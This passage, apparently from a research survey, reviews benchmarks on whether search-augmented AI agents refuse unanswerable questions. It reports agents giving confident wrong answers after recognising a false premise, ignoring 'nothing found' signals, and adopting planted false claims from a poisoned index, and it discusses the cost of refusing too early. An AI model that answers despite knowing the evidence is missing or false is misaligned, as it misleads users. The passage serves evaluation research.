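| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.5% | 18.7% | 55.1% | 4.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 56.6% | 4.8% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
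| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 67.3% | 7.5% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1% | 15.6% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 32.5% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 64.2% | 6.7% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

The best correct refusal rate with search was 42.9%, and nine of the ten models did worse with search than without it. The overturned and rescued shares have different denominators, so they can't be subtracted. For Qwen3.5-397B, search changed about 75 of 368 correct refusals to other outcomes and about 88 of 521 other outcomes to correct refusals, a small net gain. Because each condition ran only once, some changes in both directions may be due to chance.

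The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 almost always finished, and its wrong answers rose from 68.8% without search to 72.7% with it. Qwen3.6-27B's wrong answers fell from 47.2% to 26.1%, but it ran out of budget on more than half of the questions. Of the runs it finished, 36% ended in a correct refusal, close to its 34% without search. Unfinished runs therefore seem to account for most of its decline, although the questions it finished may have been easier.

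The number of runs that used up their search budget also depends on the test's design, because the researchers did not request a final response after the eighth search. If they had, some of these runs would have ended in refusals and others in wrong answers.

Every model did best when the defect came at the end of the question. Qwen3.5-397B's rate was 55.4% for defects at the end, 31.2% in the middle and 29.6% at the start. The mix of causes can't explain the gap between middle and end, because false premises make up 59% of the questions in both groups. It may explain part of the gap between start and end, because false premises make up only 41% of the questions with a defect at the start. False premises were the easiest cause for every model (17.1 to 59.0%), and missing details the hardest (1.2 to 11.6%). Search results can contradict a false premise, but when a detail is missing, the model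 may fill it in. For example, given a question about which criteria "we" had to meet to adopt the euro, Qwen3.5-397B assumed that "we" meant the United Kingdom.

When models refused, they gave the intended reason 85 to 98% of the time, so the difficulty was mostly in deciding to refuse. In 41 to 60% of finished runs, a judge model found a point at which a retrieved document revealed the defect or the model stated it. Models searched again after the first such point in 12 to 58% of those runs. GPT-5.4, for example, was asked about the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia*. Its first search gave it enough to recognise the mistake, but it generated another 15,248 tokens and answered with a song by Olivia Newton-John.

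These rates describe what models do when they are not told that they can refuse and their thinking modes are off. The benchmark has no answerable questions, so it cannot show whether a model with a high rate refuses too much. The labels are imperfect, since 80 of 89 sampled questions passed a manual check. The judge, GLM-5.1, was also one of the ten models tested, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 86 responses.

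### Does access to search discourage refusal?

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark OverSearchQA in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Half of its 1,188 questions are answerable, and the other half are unanswerable for the same three reasons. The researchers matched the two halves for length and meaning. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is unanswerable because "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state, and its answerable counterpart specifies the country.

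Nine models answered questions without search and with up to ten searches per question. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered the correct refusal rate from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper gives these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the rates without search.

Much of the drop in refusals comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose refusal rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' rates fell by only 2.5 points on average. These results are much weaker evidence that search discourages refusal than those from HopRefusalBench, where questions need several steps and many models ran out of searches.

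Telling six models with search that they could abstain raised their average correct refusal rate from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Such an instruction might therefore also raise the rates in HopRefusalBench. With more reasoning, o4-mini's correct refusal rate fell slightly, from 46.6% at low effort to 45.4% at high effort.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues also measure what each correct response costs:

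Tokens per correctness = total cost ÷ number of correct responses

Usage for a question is the number of tokens the model generates, plus a quarter of the tokens it reads, plus 500 for each search. If the model generates 300 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice, usage is 300 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,800. A correct refusal counts as a correct response. The average score doubled with search, from 382 to 765.

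When the researchers raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, while the cost kept rising and correct refusals kept falling. The cost is useful only alongside separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. A model that refused every question in a few words, without searching, would be right half the time, and its cost per correct response would be well under 100, lower than that of any model with search in the study.

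### When the answer is missing from the index

Chandradevan and colleagues tested agents on questions with known answers, once with the full index of 21 million passages and once with the evidence hidden. They used 300 HotpotQA questions and the 257 Natural Questions left after their filtering. Agents could search up to eight times and were asked for a final answer after the eighth search. The general prompt told them to write "unknown" if they could not answer, but Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to search, used its own prompt.

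A search engine normally returns its closest matches even when none is useful. The researchers therefore also tried a search tool that replaced the passages with a short message that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information. The table gives results on Natural Questions with the evidence hidden. The "no answer" column is what remains after subtracting the published rates.

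| Agent | Refused | Wrong | Right from memory | No answer | Average searches | Refused when told of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 79.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 69.6% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.0 | 99.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 50.6% | 14.8% | 19.0% | 4.1 | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 29.2% | 2.2 | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 52.9% | 41.6% | 5.1% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
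| Search-R1 | 0% | 94.2% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 2.9 | 0.8% |

With the ordinary tool, no agent refused more than about a fifth of these questions. The two Qwen3 models refused nearly all of them once the tool reported the miss, so they can decline when the evidence is clearly absent. The message barely affected the two newest Claude models, which continued to answer from memory. Instructing them to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence worked better, raising Opus 5.5's refusal rate to 21.4%. The wrong-answer rates are upper bounds, because string matching counts some correct answers as wrong.

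The message came from researchers who knew that the evidence was hidden, whereas a real tool has to detect missing evidence without that knowledge. One detector, calibrated to raise false alarms on at most 5% of answerable runs, increased Qwen3-8B's refusal rate only from 15.2% to 25.7%. A stricter language model judge increased it to 53.7%, but also reported a miss in 28% of the runs where the index contained the answer.

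The experiment also makes early refusal look safer than it is. The researchers showed the message only when the whole index lacked the answer, so refusing after the first search was always right. In practice, a tool may be able to report only that one query failed. An agent that refused at the first such message would miss answers that a better query could find.

### What makes an agent stop?

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents recognised bad search results, but most rarely acted on this. The researchers replaced search results with unrelated paragraphs and asked the agents, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful. They called the results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions.

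Zhang and colleagues measure when search agents stop and answer from memory, and the same method could measure when they refuse. Comparing runs at the same step, they take the probability of stopping when the agent has judged every result useless and subtract the probability when an earlier result was useful but the latest was not. The difference is zero for an agent that stops after a fixed number of steps and positive for one that responds to accumulating bad results. For four open models it was between −0.11 and −0.02. Telling the smaller models their search budget made them answer just before the deadline, and doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. A program that forced an answer after five useless results raised the difference to at least 0.33.

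Training can make agents refuse less often. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that scored both wrong answers and refusals as zero. Within 100 training steps, the model's refusal rate on questions with deleted evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% across three runs. The models they tested refused only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was present.

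The same study shows how an agent can stop searching too early when the evidence looks sufficient. When the researchers added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the index, Search-R1's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to 1.89. Copies of a true claim had almost the same effect. A single copy of the false claim may support an answer and so meet the definition of sufficient context, even though another search could have found the original source and exposed the claim as false.

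In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) seem to find that training has the opposite effect. They labelled the evidence after every search in 28,493 runs as good if it was both clear and sufficient. In 63.1% of runs, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered without ever having good evidence, compared with 35.3% for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The share of runs that reached good evidence but gave no answer rose with training, from 3.0% to 8.5%.

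Both results can be true. An agent that searches better will more often have good evidence when it answers, even if it is no more willing to refuse. Deleting the evidence removes that advantage. Shao and colleagues also excluded questions that a stronger model had justifiably declined, so their test provides little evidence about refusals when no answer can be found.

### Deployed research products

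Few results cover refusal by commercial research products. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research on OverSearchQA. It was more accurate on answerable questions than GPT-4o-mini without search or o4-mini with search, but had the lowest correct refusal rate of the three. Its cost per correct response was about 38,900, compared with 1,020 for o4-mini with ordinary search.

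Tests from the second half of 2026 mostly measure things other than refusal. *DRBench Pro* (2026) scores how much of the relevant material a report covers. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave Gemini Deep Research misleading documents while leaving its web search on, and the product adopted the false conclusion in 27% of cases with one document and 54% with three. This shows a failure to reject bad evidence, but it doesn't measure how often the product would refuse if it found no evidence.

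*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) groups 1,922 research-agent responses to underspecified requests by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption or missed the ambiguity. HopRefusalBench would count an answer based on a stated assumption as wrong, although a user might find an answer that begins "If you mean the United Kingdom" helpful.

### What should an evaluator record?

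Correct and false refusal rates still apply to an agent's final response, provided that the evaluator labels everything the agent has retrieved, not just the last results. The evaluator should also report both rates separately for questions whose answer is in the collection and questions whose answer is not, which would reveal agent A's early refusals. Coverage and selective accuracy stay the same, with unfinished runs counted as unanswered. Retrieval recall should cover the documents from all searches combined, and it now measures the agent's queries as well as the search engine.

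Labeling whether the evidence is sufficient after each search shows when an agent could first have answered. An evaluator can then count the searches the agent made after it had enough evidence, and the answerable questions it refused while it still had searches left. If the collection has no answer, the number of searches before refusal shows how much effort the agent spent. Evaluators should also report the search limit and any request for a final response, because both affect how many runs end without a reply.

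Labelling after every search gives a judge more chances to make a mistake, as splitting a context into chunks did for FLAMe. If errors are independent and occur at the same 5% rate, a judge would wrongly accept insufficient evidence at least once in 34% of eight-search runs. This matters most when the judge controls the agent, because its first "stop" ends the search. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) added such a judge to Search-R1. The judge cut searches by 3.7% and lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 0.6 points.
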